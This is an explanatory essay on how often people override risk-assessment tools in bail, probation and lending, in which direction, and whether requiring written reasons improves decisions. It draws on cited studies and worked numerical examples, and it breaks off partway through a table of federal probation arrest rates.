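# Overriding risk tools: how often people do it, in which direction, and whether written reasons help

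## What an override is and how its rate and direction are measured

A risk tool is a procedure for estimating how likely a harm is in a particular case, such as a defendant missing court, a parent hurting a child, or a borrower no longer paying. Courts, probation offices, child-welfare hotlines, hospitals and banks use such tools, and many let a person depart from the result. The usual argument for this is that people know things a score leaves out. But people also make mistakes and hold prejudices, which is often why the institution adopted a score. Researchers have counted these departures and tried to find out whether they improve decisions, and many institutions ask anyone who departs to write down why. AI developers have written similar rules for their own models, known as safety frameworks, which tie safeguards or pauses to the level of danger a model reaches, and they also allow themselves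 exceptions.

A score by itself doesn't recommend a decision, so there is nothing to override. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, written for American courts that use a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment, states that the scores alone do not direct a judge to release or detain anyone. Each jurisdiction has to build a grid that turns scores into presumptive conditions of release. Together, the score and grid form a decision rule, which is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a case into a recommended decision.

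### One bail case

Virginia's bail tool scores defendants on eight factors, using the points listed in the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' manual, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021). Suppose police arrest a man for felony theft (3 points). He is on probation (2), has another charge pending (2), has an old conviction (2) and has twice missed court (1). He has no violent convictions and no history of drug abuse. He works 25 hours a week, which is above the manual's 20-hour threshold for employment. His total is 10 out of 14, which puts him at Level 5 of 6. A grid called the Praxis combines that level with the type of charge. For a non-violent felony at Level 5, the cell reads "release", with weekly face-to-face supervision. One more point would put him at Level 6, where every cell reads "detain".

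A pretrial officer, who interviews defendants in jail and prepares a report for the court, then enters her own recommendation. Suppose she expects the defendant to flee and recommends detention. The software marks her entry as inconsistent with the Praxis and requires her to type a reason. If the judge reads the report and detains the defendant, that is an override, because it is a final decision that differs from the rule's recommendation and the judge has the authority to make it. If the judge releases him, the officer has tried to bring about an override and failed.

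Virginia's manual uses "override" for what the officer did, so it helps to call hers a front-line override to distinguish it from a judge's. Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) describes the recommendations as not binding on the court. The state's software compares the judge's decision with the officer's recommendation, not with the grid. It therefore records agreement if the judge detains our defendant and a departure if the judge releases him, as the grid recommended. Anyone who used that field to count judicial overrides would get this case backwards.

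Published research has a milder version of the same problem. In *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues (2024) studied judges in a large southeastern county where the grid had no "detain" cell. The detention advice came from pretrial staff, so the study's figures partly measure how far judges agree with staff.

Front-line staff also have their own motives for overriding. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, most of them in Virginia. One officer recommended against bail in rape cases so that the agency could not be blamed for a later crime: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Officers can also change the tool's recommendation in ways that are not counted as overrides. Two officers in one agency gave Riley different thresholds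 for employment, 20 and 30 hours a week, and the stricter one would put the man in the example at Level 6. Another officer described revisiting the employment and drug answers in borderline cases to see whether a change would flip the recommendation. If it does, the file shows no override, because the officer's recommendation now matches the grid's.

Virginia also requires each agency to follow the Praxis at least 85% of the time, which limits overrides to 15%. Officers can stay under that limit by adding persuasive notes about aggravating or mitigating facts instead of formally overriding the Praxis. A low override rate among front-line officers there partly reflects the limit.

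Disagreeing with a tool is an override only if the decision-maker saw its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) compared a Wisconsin judge's decisions with the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations in cases where the judge had not seen them, and the two differed a little over 30% of the time. A researcher who matches old decisions to scores after the fact will therefore count many disagreements as overrides even though the decision-makers had no score to consider.

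### Policy overrides and discretionary ones

Some overrides follow written policy. In federal probation, officers score people under supervision on 15 predictors and place them in one of four risk levels. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision* (Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, 2016) describes four categories of people for whom judicial policy provides for a different level: sex offenders, people with a pattern of persistent violence, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal histories. A change on one of these grounds is a policy override. All other overrides are discretionary and rest on the officer's own judgment of the individual.

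A policy override works much like a second rule added to the first, so its rate mostly reflects how many cases of the listed kind arrive. Only discretionary overrides carry much information about human judgment, and the labels in the files are unreliable. When Cohen and colleagues ran text-mining software over the written reasons for 3,121 overrides that officers had filed as discretionary, they found that 45% rested on policy grounds.

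Institutions differ in how fully they want to set out the criteria for overrides in advance. Virginia's agencies asked the state for uniform criteria for overriding the Praxis, but the department answered that officers should decide case by case, with a supervisor's approval. APPR accepts listed exceptions, such as one for a first-time defendant who faces a grave violent charge and would otherwise score very low, but warns that too many exceptions may overshadow the rule.

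### Direction

Researchers have no standard terms for the direction of an override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) distinguish harsh overrides from lenient ones. Bechtel and colleagues call detention against advice an override and release against advice an "underride". The terms "protective" and "permissive" are easier to apply across fields. A protective override is more cautious than the rule about the harm the rule predicts, for example by detaining someone, opening an investigation, refusing a loan or holding back an AI model. A permissive override is less cautious about that harm.

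Both words are relative to that one harm. Detention protects the public from what a released defendant might do, but it harms the defendant. The research that Bechtel and colleagues review links it to lost jobs and housing, more guilty pleas and longer sentences. It also links detention to more missed court dates and new arrests, so a protective override can make the predicted harm more likely. The label doesn't describe anyone's motive. One of Riley's officers recommended jail for homeless daily heroin users because she thought they would die outside. Virginia's tool does not predict overdose, but her recommendation still counts as protective because it was more cautious than the grid's about missed court dates and new crimes.

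### Counting

An override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations that someone could have overridden. Most confusion about the rate comes from the second number. In an invented office with 1,000 cases, for example, the rule flags 100 as high risk and 900 as low.

| Rule's recommendation | Cases | Followed | Overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain (high risk) | 100 | 50 | 50 released | 50% permissive |
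| Release (low risk) | 900 | 810 | 90 restrained | 10% protective |
| All cases | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 14% overall |

The rule alone would have restrained 100 people. Reviewers released 50 of them but restrained 90 people the rule had not flagged, so they restrained 140 in total and made the system stricter overall. Critics could accurately cite the same decisions as evidence that reviewers are too lenient, because they ignored half of all warnings, or too harsh, because 90 of their 140 overrides (64%) went against the person being assessed.

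The overall rate is an average of the two directional rates, weighted by the share of cases the rule puts on each side: 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%. It can therefore change even when reviewers' behaviour doesn't. If the rule had flagged 400 of the 1,000 people and the directional rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would be 26%. The overall rate can also stay the same when behaviour changes a lot. Reviewers who release only 5 of the 100 flagged people and restrain 135 of the 900 others also have an overall rate of 14%, though they are far harsher. Readers can therefore learn very little from a single override rate, and even less if its denominator isn't stated.

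In a system with four risk levels, such as federal probation, a person at the lowest level can only move up and a person at the highest can only move down, so each direction's override rate has to be calculated from only the cases that could move that way. Money bail also makes it harder to classify a decision as release or detention. Angelova and colleagues reasonably count a defendant who cannot pay as detained, but as a result, whether a judge's bail order is an override can depend on the defendant's savings.

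### What a high rate can mean

If judges override half of the detention recommendations, and the denominators are right, the rule may be bad. In the county that Bechtel and colleagues studied, staff advised detention for 78% of 8,486 defendants, although about three-quarters of them scored in the lower half of the scale for missing court. Judges detained 39%. The researchers suggest that the recommendations were unusually conservative and that judges were tempering them. That is plausible, but judges may also have agreed with staff about the risks and been more willing to accept those risks.

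Having a different tolerance for risk is different from finding a mistake in the rule. Every cut-off reflects a choice about how much detention is justified to prevent a given amount of crime, and statistics cannot settle that choice. A judge who would detain defendants at Level 5, when Virginia's grid mostly recommends detention only from Level 6, may still accept every score as accurate.

A judge may also override the tool because they disagree with it about who is dangerous. Angelova and colleagues trace this disagreement to two sources: the judge weighs the shared facts differently, or uses private information, meaning facts that the judge can see and the tool does not use. Private information can be very useful, such as a credible threat against a witness. It can also be noise, and Angelova and colleagues give the example of whether the local football team won that week. Overrides based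 on useful information and overrides based on noise look the same in a table of rates. The researchers compare each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate, to separate skill at predicting risk from tolerance for it.

### The missing-outcome problem

Bail overrides can be judged by what happened afterwards only when the defendant was released. A detained defendant cannot skip court or commit a new crime outside, so his outcome doesn't show what he would have done if free. The human decision therefore determines which outcomes anyone can see. Statisticians call this selective labels, the term used in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

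In the hypothetical office, if restraint means jail, we can observe what people did after the 50 permissive overrides, but not what the people detained by the 90 protective overrides would have done if released. The records would look the same whether all 90 detentions prevented a crime or none did. This also gives reviewers an incentive to detain, because a mistaken release can end up in the newspaper, while a mistaken detention leaves no event to report.

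Looking only at released people does not solve this problem. In the county Bechtel and colleagues studied, among released defendants whose cases had closed, 17% of those whom judges freed against staff advice were arrested again, compared with 7% of those freed in line with it. But staff had advised detention mostly for people with higher scores, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for scores and other characteristics. The comparison also leaves out everyone who stayed in jail.

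Released defendants with the same recorded facts can show how detained defendants would have behaved if released, but only if the records contain everything that mattered. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the case where the judge acts on facts outside the data, which leaves a range of possible answers. Getting a single figure requires assuming that, among people with the same recorded facts, release was unrelated to how they would have behaved, and that every type of defendant had some chance of release. The first assumption comes close to assuming that judges have no useful private information, which is the point in dispute.

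Angelova and colleagues first assumed that no detained defendant would have misbehaved if released, and then that all of them would have. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

Other fields have the same problem, though sometimes with overrides in the opposite direction. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid, so the results of its protective overrides are also unknown. In child welfare, *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are visible only for reports that a screener sends on for investigation. For those outcomes, the unknown results are those of permissive overrides, the decisions not to investigate.

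### The duty to give a reason

Because outcomes are hard to interpret, institutions often regulate the act of overriding instead, by requiring people to record why they departed from the rule. These documented-reason requirements take several forms.

- A menu of codes. The decision-maker picks from a fixed list, such as the four policy categories in federal probation. Codes are quick to enter and easy to count.
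- Free text. Virginia's officers write a short paragraph, and federal probation officers owe a "comprehensive justification" for a discretionary override.
- Supervisor approval. Federal probation requires it for both policy and discretionary overrides, so somebody has to be persuaded before the override takes effect.
- A reason that peers can see. The version that researchers have tested in clinics, accountable justification, puts a doctor's free-text reason in the patient's record, where colleagues can read it.
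- A published reason, as when a court issues a written opinion that the parties and the public can read.

Institutions combine these in ways that differ in who writes the reason, who reads it, and whether anyone can still stop the decision. Virginia's software has a box for why the judge did not follow the recommendation, but the manual for filling it in is written for pretrial staff. The reason on file may therefore be an officer's account of what the judge was thinking.

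## Models of when discretion helps and what a duty to give reasons does

The value of any of these duties depends on how good the overrides would be without it. An override improves on the rule when the private information behind it outweighs the noise and bias it brings. The classic argument for allowing overrides comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would disregard the equation. The standard reply, which Meehl also made, is that people treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

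### Too many broken legs

Even a careful reviewer can make more bad overrides than good ones. Suppose she checks 1,000 recommendations. The rule leaves out a decisive fact in 20 cases and is right in the other 980. She spots 18 of the 20, but she also thinks she sees a decisive fact in 5% of the ordinary cases, which adds 49 mistaken overrides. She has classified about 95% of the cases correctly, yet only 18 of her 67 overrides (27%) are right. For her good overrides to match her bad ones, she would have to wrongly override fewer than 2% of the ordinary cases. If 200 of the 1,000 cases were exceptional, the same reviewer would make 180 good overrides and 40 bad ones. The value of discretion therefore depends on how often the rule misses something important, as well as on the reviewer's skill.

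Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, tell a story from the University of Oregon that helps explain why special facts mislead people. Dawes wanted to screen out weak applicants to the graduate programme in psychology by their grades and test scores alone. He told the rest of the admissions committee that they would see only applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly included some who had failed but seemed to have a particular strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them high enough to have any chance of admission. For every low scorer with a particular strength, there was a higher scorer with a comparable one.

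Bail reviewers can make the corresponding mistake. A judge hears that a high-scoring defendant has a supportive mother and concludes that his score is too high. But many of the past defendants with that score had supportive mothers too, and the score's failure rate already includes them. A fact justifies an override only if, like a broken leg, it makes a large difference to the risk and is uncommon among people with the same score.

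Extra information doesn't always help, even when experts collect it in person. Dawes and colleagues report a one-year follow-up of people released on parole in Pennsylvania, whose interviewers had met them and had their records. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted failure on parole, and the highest correlation was 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is also poor. The interviewers' ratings correlated more strongly with how serious any new crime was (0.27), but a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated more strongly still (0.45). The researchers could follow only people the board had released, but that was about 85%, so the missing-outcome problem is milder here than in most bail data.

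Those interviewers were making their own predictions rather than correcting a rule's. In an experiment closer to overriding, researchers told people that a simple rule picked baseball's most valuable player correctly 70% of the time, and let them choose for themselves. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by applying it every time. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tested letting people override a rule in only a few contexts. Unlike the participants in the baseball experiment, a pretrial officer has a fresh interview with the person concerned.

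Most of the exceptions came from medicine. In one study, a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted their outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system did. A later version of the system predicted who would survive to leave hospital better than that kind of judgment did. A rule can therefore include useful private information once somebody works out how to record it. The best remaining grounds for overriding are facts too rare or too hard to code for the rule to include.

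### Blame and pay

Reviewers also respond to what happens to them if they are wrong. If people notice and blame only one kind of error, reviewers should tend to make overrides that avoid it, even when their information hasn't changed. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, built a model in which a recommendation both supplies information and changes how much the decision-maker wants to avoid a mistake.

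A judge in the model chooses between detention and release. Let N be the loss from needlessly detaining someone who would have behaved well, and H the loss from releasing someone who then does harm. The judge estimates the probability of harm from everything available, including the recommendation. Release is the better choice when that probability is no higher than N / (N + H). If N is 1 and H is 4, the cut-off is 20%.

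Suppose that the tool recommends detention, and that a judge who releases the defendant faces extra blame, B, if he does harm. The cut-off falls to N / (N + H + B). With B at 5, it is 10%. A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 15% will then detain him, although she thinks release is the better decision for everyone else. The recommendation has changed her decision, even if she learned nothing about the defendant from it, because she would now be blamed more for a mistake.

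As long as the judge and the institution agree about N and H, this extra blame can only make decisions worse, because it leads the judge to ignore information that the tool lacks. The damage is largest where outcomes are hard to predict. A judge who is certain that a defendant will behave well expects no mistake and no blame, so she releases him even if the tool recommends detention. But most bail cases are uncertain. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings, a recommendation can lead to worse decisions than having none.

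Blame is usually lopsided outside the courts too. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test might annoy an insurer, while one who skips a recommended test and misses a disease might face a lawsuit. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the same behaviour from loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people treat the recommendation as their starting point and feel losses relative to it twice as strongly as gains, the effect is the same as setting B equal to H. A judge could therefore defer too much even if nobody would criticise her.

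Blaming judges for going against the tool reduces permissive overrides but creates no protective ones. Protective overrides arise when judges are blamed for any release that goes wrong, whatever the tool advised. If a harmful release is 9 times as bad as a needless detention for the judge, but only 4 times as bad for the public, she will detain anyone whose risk is above 10%, whatever the tool recommends. That includes defendants with a 15% risk, whom a well-designed rule would release. A recommendation to release may shield her from some of the blame, since she can point to it afterwards. Introducing a tool could therefore reduce needless detention in places where judges had been protecting themselves. Albright's research on bail in Kentucky fits this part of the model, because recommendations there changed how judges weighed risks.

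Pay can push overrides the other way. Suppose a bank loses 1 when it refuses a good borrower and 4 when it lends to someone who defaults. Its best cut-off is again a 20% risk of default. A loan officer shares these priorities but also earns a commission worth 1 on every loan granted. Refusing a loan now costs him the commission as well, so his cut-off rises to 40%. If the bank's rule refuses everyone above 20%, he will want to make permissive overrides for everyone between 20% and 40%. The real effect could be larger, since the commission arrives at once and the default perhaps years later. But the direction depends on what the employer pays for. An officer paid for each file he closes, whether or not he grants the loan, has a reason to accept the score's recommendation.

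An institution that has no control over who gets blamed can still change the tool's advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending detention less often when judges are afraid to go against a detention recommendation, and giving no recommendation in borderline cases. Withholding a recommendation loses some information, but it leaves the judge free to use what she knows.

### A written reason as a cost

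A judge is blamed only if an override goes wrong, but a required explanation takes time however the override turns out. McLaughlin and Spiess cover this case too, as a fixed burden, W, on any deviation from the tool's recommendation. When the tool recommends detention, the cut-off for release becomes (N − W) / (N + H). With N at 1, H at 4 and W at 0.5, it is 10%, the same as with the blame in the earlier example. But if W rises above 1, the judge will never release against advice, even when she is certain that the defendant is harmless. Blame for mistakes, however severe, could never have that effect. A required explanation can therefore stop someone from acting on a real broken leg, if that person cares too little about the case to write it.

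A judge who reads the evidence correctly and shares the public's priorities overrides the tool only when it is worth doing, so adding a burden to overriding can only do harm. The burden can help only if the judge overrates her own information or has the wrong priorities. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that a burden on deviating may improve decisions in the second case, when the decision-maker's priorities already differ from the designer's.

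A judge who is too lenient might count a harmful release as only 1.5, which puts her cut-off for detention at 40% when it should be 20%. If the burden of writing reasons is 0.5, her cut-off falls to 20% where the tool recommends detention but rises to 60% where it recommends release. The requirement corrects her permissive overrides, but it also suppresses protective overrides, which she was already too reluctant to make. An institution that knows which way its staff lean may do better to require reasons only for overrides in that direction.

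Economists model this kind of discretion as delegation. A principal, such as a court system or a bank, leaves a decision to an agent who knows more but wants something slightly different, and the principal cannot tie the agent's pay to the decision. One solution is to limit the agent's choices. Amador and Bagwell (2011), in *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation*, work out when it is best to let the agent choose freely within a range. They apply this to trade agreements, in which governments accept a ceiling on tariffs. A bail system could similarly let judges move a defendant up or down one risk level but no further.

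The other solution is to make some choices unpleasant, for example by requiring an hour of paperwork. Economists call this money burning because, unlike a fine, which goes to somebody, the agent's loss benefits nobody. Amador and Bagwell (2020), in *Money burning in the theory of delegation*, give sufficient conditions for such waste to be part of the best contract. A ban stops every override, including those prompted by an important fact the tool doesn't take into account, whereas a long form still lets people override when they think the case is worth an hour's work. But the form filters overrides by how much people want to make them, so it also lets through people who are determined and wrong.

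Ambrus and Egorov (2017), in *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, find that money burning, such as requiring paperwork, is more likely when the principal is more sensitive than the agent to the choice of action. They note that this fits the common impression that large organisations are more bureaucratic. They also find it more likely when the contract is constrained more by a floor on the agent's pay, such as a minimum wage, than by the need to keep the agent from leaving. Courts look like an extreme case, because an administrator cannot cut a judge's salary after a bad release. Paperwork may be one of the few penalties available, which would help explain why public institutions use it so much, whether or not it improves their decisions.

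Giving a reason can also constrain later decisions. Schauer (2009, "Giving Reasons") observes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. If he says he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa, a friend may reasonably ask him to give to another charity that does the same. He can still refuse, perhaps because the charities differ or because he is out of money, but he is now expected to explain why.

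Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise. A court that gives a reason leads people to rely on it, and so has less freedom in future cases. But courts do not always keep to the reasons they give. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court held that courts could not enforce racial restrictions in property deeds, because enforcing private discrimination makes it an act of the state. The Court later declined to apply that reasoning to every will, contract and trespass case in which someone asked a court to enforce discrimination.

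Giving a reason commits a judge to treating similar cases alike. If she writes that she released a high-scoring defendant because he has a steady job, she must release the next high-scoring defendant with a steady job, find a difference between them, or look inconsistent. Knowing this, she may drop an override that rests on a passing mood. She may also drop a good override that rests on something she noticed but cannot turn into a general statement, or she may write a reason so narrow that it commits her to nothing. Schauer expects courts that want to stay flexible to keep their reasons narrow. The commitment also depends on someone reading the reasons later and holding the writer to them. Lawyers do this with court opinions, but hardly anyone does it with the reasons a probation officer types into a form.

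### Reputation and reflection

On this account, having to give a reason changes how willing people are to act on their judgment, but not the judgment itself. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual expectation among lawyers that writing reasons and being more accountable make judges think more carefully and follow legal norms more strictly. These two effects may conflict, because a judge who thinks harder about a case might find better grounds for departing from the rule. Katz and Zamir point out that earlier researchers had studied whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not whether it makes them more or less inclined to depart from formal rules.

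Accountability works through reputation, because the writer expects someone to read the reason and does not want to look careless or unfair. McLaughlin and Spiess note that evaluators assess American judges on the reasoning in their written opinions and are not supposed to consider how individual cases turned out. The effect of requiring a reason therefore depends heavily on the reader's preferences. If readers worry mainly about released defendants committing crimes, the requirement could make permissive overrides rarer without affecting protective ones, since caution is an easy reason to give.

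Having to write down reasons can prompt reflection even if no one reads them. Someone who has to put a hunch into words may discover that they have no basis for it. Judges sometimes say that a decision "will not write", meaning that they cannot produce an opinion that supports it. Schauer takes this as a sign that judges often sense the right result first and look for legal support afterwards. If so, having to write an opinion exposes only decisions that have no respectable support, and a fluent writer can find support for nearly anything.

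The three accounts make different predictions, which researchers can test.

- If the reason works as a cost, a dull form that nobody reads should reduce overrides as much as a paragraph that takes equally long to write. Ready-made phrases should bring the overrides back.
- If it works through reputation, the effect should depend on who reads the reason and what that person wants. Psychologists have tested this idea in laboratory experiments on accountability.
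- If it works through reflection, a private note should help too, and a larger share of the remaining overrides should be right.

People who follow the rule can also be wrong, so they would benefit from reflection too. An institution that wanted more reflection would therefore have good grounds to ask everyone for a reason. Requiring reasons only from people who depart from the rule makes more sense as a way to reduce departures.

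The legal scholar Mathilde Cohen doubts that any general account will hold. She concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any value chosen in advance, because the result depends on how judges think of the task, and the court's social make-up shapes how they think of it. On her view, requiring reasons could improve decisions in one office but be a mere formality in another.

### One hundred contemplated overrides

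An invented example shows the difference between reducing the number of overrides and improving their quality. Staff at an agency want to override the rule in 100 cases. The override would be right in 40 cases, with a benefit of 1 each, and wrong in 60, with a loss of 1 each, for a net result of −20. The agency then requires a written reason, and the number of overrides falls by half. The table gives three possible results.

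| | Right | Wrong | Share right | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 40 | 60 | 40% | −20 |
| Writing deters 10 right and 40 wrong | 30 | 20 | 60% | +10 |
| Writing deters 20 right and 30 wrong | 20 | 30 | 40% | −10 |
| Writing deters 30 right and 20 wrong | 10 | 40 | 20% | −30 |

The number of overrides falls from 100 to 50 in all three cases, so the agency cannot tell from the override rate which result it got. In the first case, staff drop mostly bad overrides, as the reflection account predicts, and the remaining ones are better on average. In the second, staff drop good and bad overrides in equal proportion. The remaining overrides are no better than before, but the agency still gains 10 because overrides were harmful on average and there are now fewer of them. The third result could happen if the people with the best information are also the busiest, or if their reasons are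 the hardest to put into words.

Writing explanations also takes staff time. In the best case, the requirement improves the result by 30 and staff write 50 explanations, so it is worth having only if the time spent on each one is valued at less than 0.6, in the same units as the overrides. In the proportional case, the limit is 0.2. The agency should also consider banning overrides, which would give a net result of 0 and need no explanations. A ban is better than the requirement in the proportional case, however little time the explanations take. It is better even in the best case if the time spent on each explanation is valued at more than 0.2.

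These sums treat every mistake as equally serious. If a wrong override did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best case would come to 30 − 80 = −50, and a ban would be better. An agency has to decide how bad each kind of error is before it can judge whether 60% right is good enough.

A requirement to write reasons does harm if overrides are good on average and it deters right and wrong ones at the same rate. Suppose that 60 of 100 contemplated overrides are right and 40 are wrong, for a net benefit of 20. If the requirement deters half of each, 30 right and 20 wrong ones remain, and the net benefit falls to 10, before counting the time spent writing. The table's most successful case also ends with 30 right and 20 wrong overrides. An auditor who checked only the overrides made after the requirement began would therefore find 60% of them right in both agencies, although the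 requirement had helped one and harmed the other.

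## Court and probation records: how often risk tools are overridden, and which way

Most overrides in published court and probation records are protective. Override rates vary widely, partly because institutions differ and partly because researchers include different cases in the denominator.

### Judges and release recommendations

In New York City, staff interview people under arrest before their first court hearing and score them from 0 to 25 on how likely they are to return to court. The tool, called the Release Assessment, gives the judge one of three recommendations: release without conditions, consider all options, or anything other than release without conditions. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared these recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions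 in 88% of all cases, including 79% of those involving violent felonies and 77% of those involving nonviolent felonies. Judges granted it in 63% of all cases and 25% of violent felony cases.

When the tool recommended unconditional release, judges imposed something stricter in 70% of violent felony cases, 49% of nonviolent felony cases and 17% of misdemeanour cases. When it recommended against unconditional release, they granted it anyway in 4% of violent felony cases, 11% of nonviolent felony cases and 25% of misdemeanour cases. Protective overrides therefore become more common as the charge gets more serious, and permissive ones become rarer. The tool's "consider all options" recommendation, given in about 4% of cases, allows any decision, so judges can't override it. Some protective overrides were to supervised release rather than bail or detention. In violent felony cases where the tool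 recommended release, judges set bail or ordered detention 41% of the time and chose supervised release 29% of the time.

The Release Assessment predicts only court attendance, and New York judges may not set bail because they think a defendant is dangerous. Yet concern about attendance does not explain the pattern of overrides well. People facing violent felony charges are more likely than others to return to court, and earlier research on New York cases linked felony weapons charges to better attendance. Judges nevertheless followed release recommendations in 48% of violent felony assault cases and only 11% of firearm and weapons cases. Worry about violence is a likelier explanation. State law gives judges some room to act on that worry, because it also lists factors they must consider, and amendments in 2022 required them to consider a history of using or possessing firearms in every case.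 Many of these overrides may therefore be attempts to prevent violence, which makes them weak evidence of whether the judge thought the tool's prediction was wrong.

Goh and colleagues conclude that judges give too much weight to criminal records and unstable housing, which the score already includes. That is probably true to some extent, but a release recommendation covers a range of scores, and people at the bottom of the range are less likely to attend court. Judges seem to take this into account. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, they granted unconditional release to 39% of people with a perfect score of 25, 29% of those with 23 or 24, and 17% of those with 19 to 22. People with past warrants tend to have lower scores, and the study doesn't control for the score itself, so some of the apparent overweighting may come from judges distinguishing between scores that get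 the same recommendation. This can't explain why they refused unconditional release to 61% of people with perfect scores. In the tool's latest validation study, 96% of released people with that score attended every court date. But judges had chosen whom to release, so the people they held might have done somewhat worse.

The overrides also created a racial gap that was absent from the recommendations. In violent felony cases, the tool recommended release for 78% of Black defendants and 77% of white ones. Judges followed that recommendation for 26% of the Black defendants and 43% of the white ones. The gap of 17 percentage points shrank to 9 after the researchers controlled for charges, criminal history, housing and other characteristics.

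Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island. They were also the most likely to release people against the tool's advice, which they did in half of the misdemeanour cases where it recommended against unconditional release. Bronx judges release more people outside violent felony cases, whatever the tool recommends, so their high rate of following release recommendations doesn't show that they trust it more.

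The same problem affects a RAND study of how much individual judges differ. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict the rate, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation unexplained. Departures from the tool often happened because judges gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did.

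Judges who followed release recommendations most often released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them least often, yet the defendants assigned to them were no more likely to reoffend. Racial gaps in detention were also smaller among judges who followed the recommendations more. The comparison avoids much of the missing-outcome problem because it covers everyone assigned to a judge, including those the judge detained. If the extra people released had been especially dangerous, the more lenient judges' caseloads should have shown more reoffending. This suggests that many of the stricter judges' protective overrides did little for public safety, provided that both groups of judges had similar defendants. The result supports releasing more people more strongly than it supports trusting the tool, since a lenient judge would follow most release recommendations anyway.

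Some of these disagreements may not be overrides, because judges may not have considered the assessment. New York's judges receive it before the hearing, but Goh and colleagues could not tell whether they considered it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of a sentencing tool that the state introduced in 2020. Even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised the tool. The study attributes the judges' behaviour to organisational factors, including different county norms about the reports that courts commission before sentencing, rather than to a general distrust of algorithms.

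### Probation and parole officers

Probation records are better evidence on this point because the officer has to enter the override. In the US federal system, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment scores each person under supervision from 0 to 18. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate, and 13 or more high. The risk level determines how closely an officer supervises the person. Under judicial policy, officers may move people up or down for the policy and discretionary reasons described earlier, but overrides should be relatively rare.

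Officers overrode 9.4% of 58,524 assessments in the 2016 study by Cohen and colleagues. In *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020), Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues extended the records to 2017 and found an override rate of 10.6% among 259,571 people, split about evenly between policy and discretionary overrides. Developers of similar tools have suggested limits of 10%, or 2% to 3%, but these are rules of thumb, and the researchers knew of no calculation of the best override rate.

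About 99% of the overrides in the larger study raised the person's risk level. Officers raised about 11.5% of the people below the top level and lowered about 0.14% of those above the bottom level. They lowered 33 of the roughly 22,000 people the tool had placed at the top level.

Policy explains part of this. Officers moved 93% of the people with sex-offender overrides to the highest level, whatever their score. Officers were supposed to start sex offenders there while they investigated, then lower the level if the person turned out not to be dangerous. The study recorded levels at the first assessment, so some of these overrides may have been temporary. The federal system has since told officers to finish a background investigation before they assign a level. But about 98% of discretionary overrides were also upward, usually by one level.

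Cohen and colleagues used the AUC to measure how overrides affected prediction. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Among people with overrides, the tool's original levels had an AUC of 0.67 for arrests within two years, and the officers' adjusted levels had an AUC of 0.56.

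For sex-offender overrides, the AUC fell from 0.66 to 0.51. That drop is almost automatic, because levels cannot rank people who are nearly all at the same level. Discretionary overrides are better evidence of officers' own judgment, and they made the ranking slightly worse, lowering the AUC from 0.67 to 0.63. These figures cover only the tenth of people who had overrides, so the effect on the whole caseload was smaller.

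The 2016 study shows the errors more directly, using arrests within one year.

| Tool's original level | Arrest rate, no override | Arrest rate, moved to the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Low/moderate | 10.9% | 10.8% |
| Moderate | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| High | 32.0% | (already highest) |

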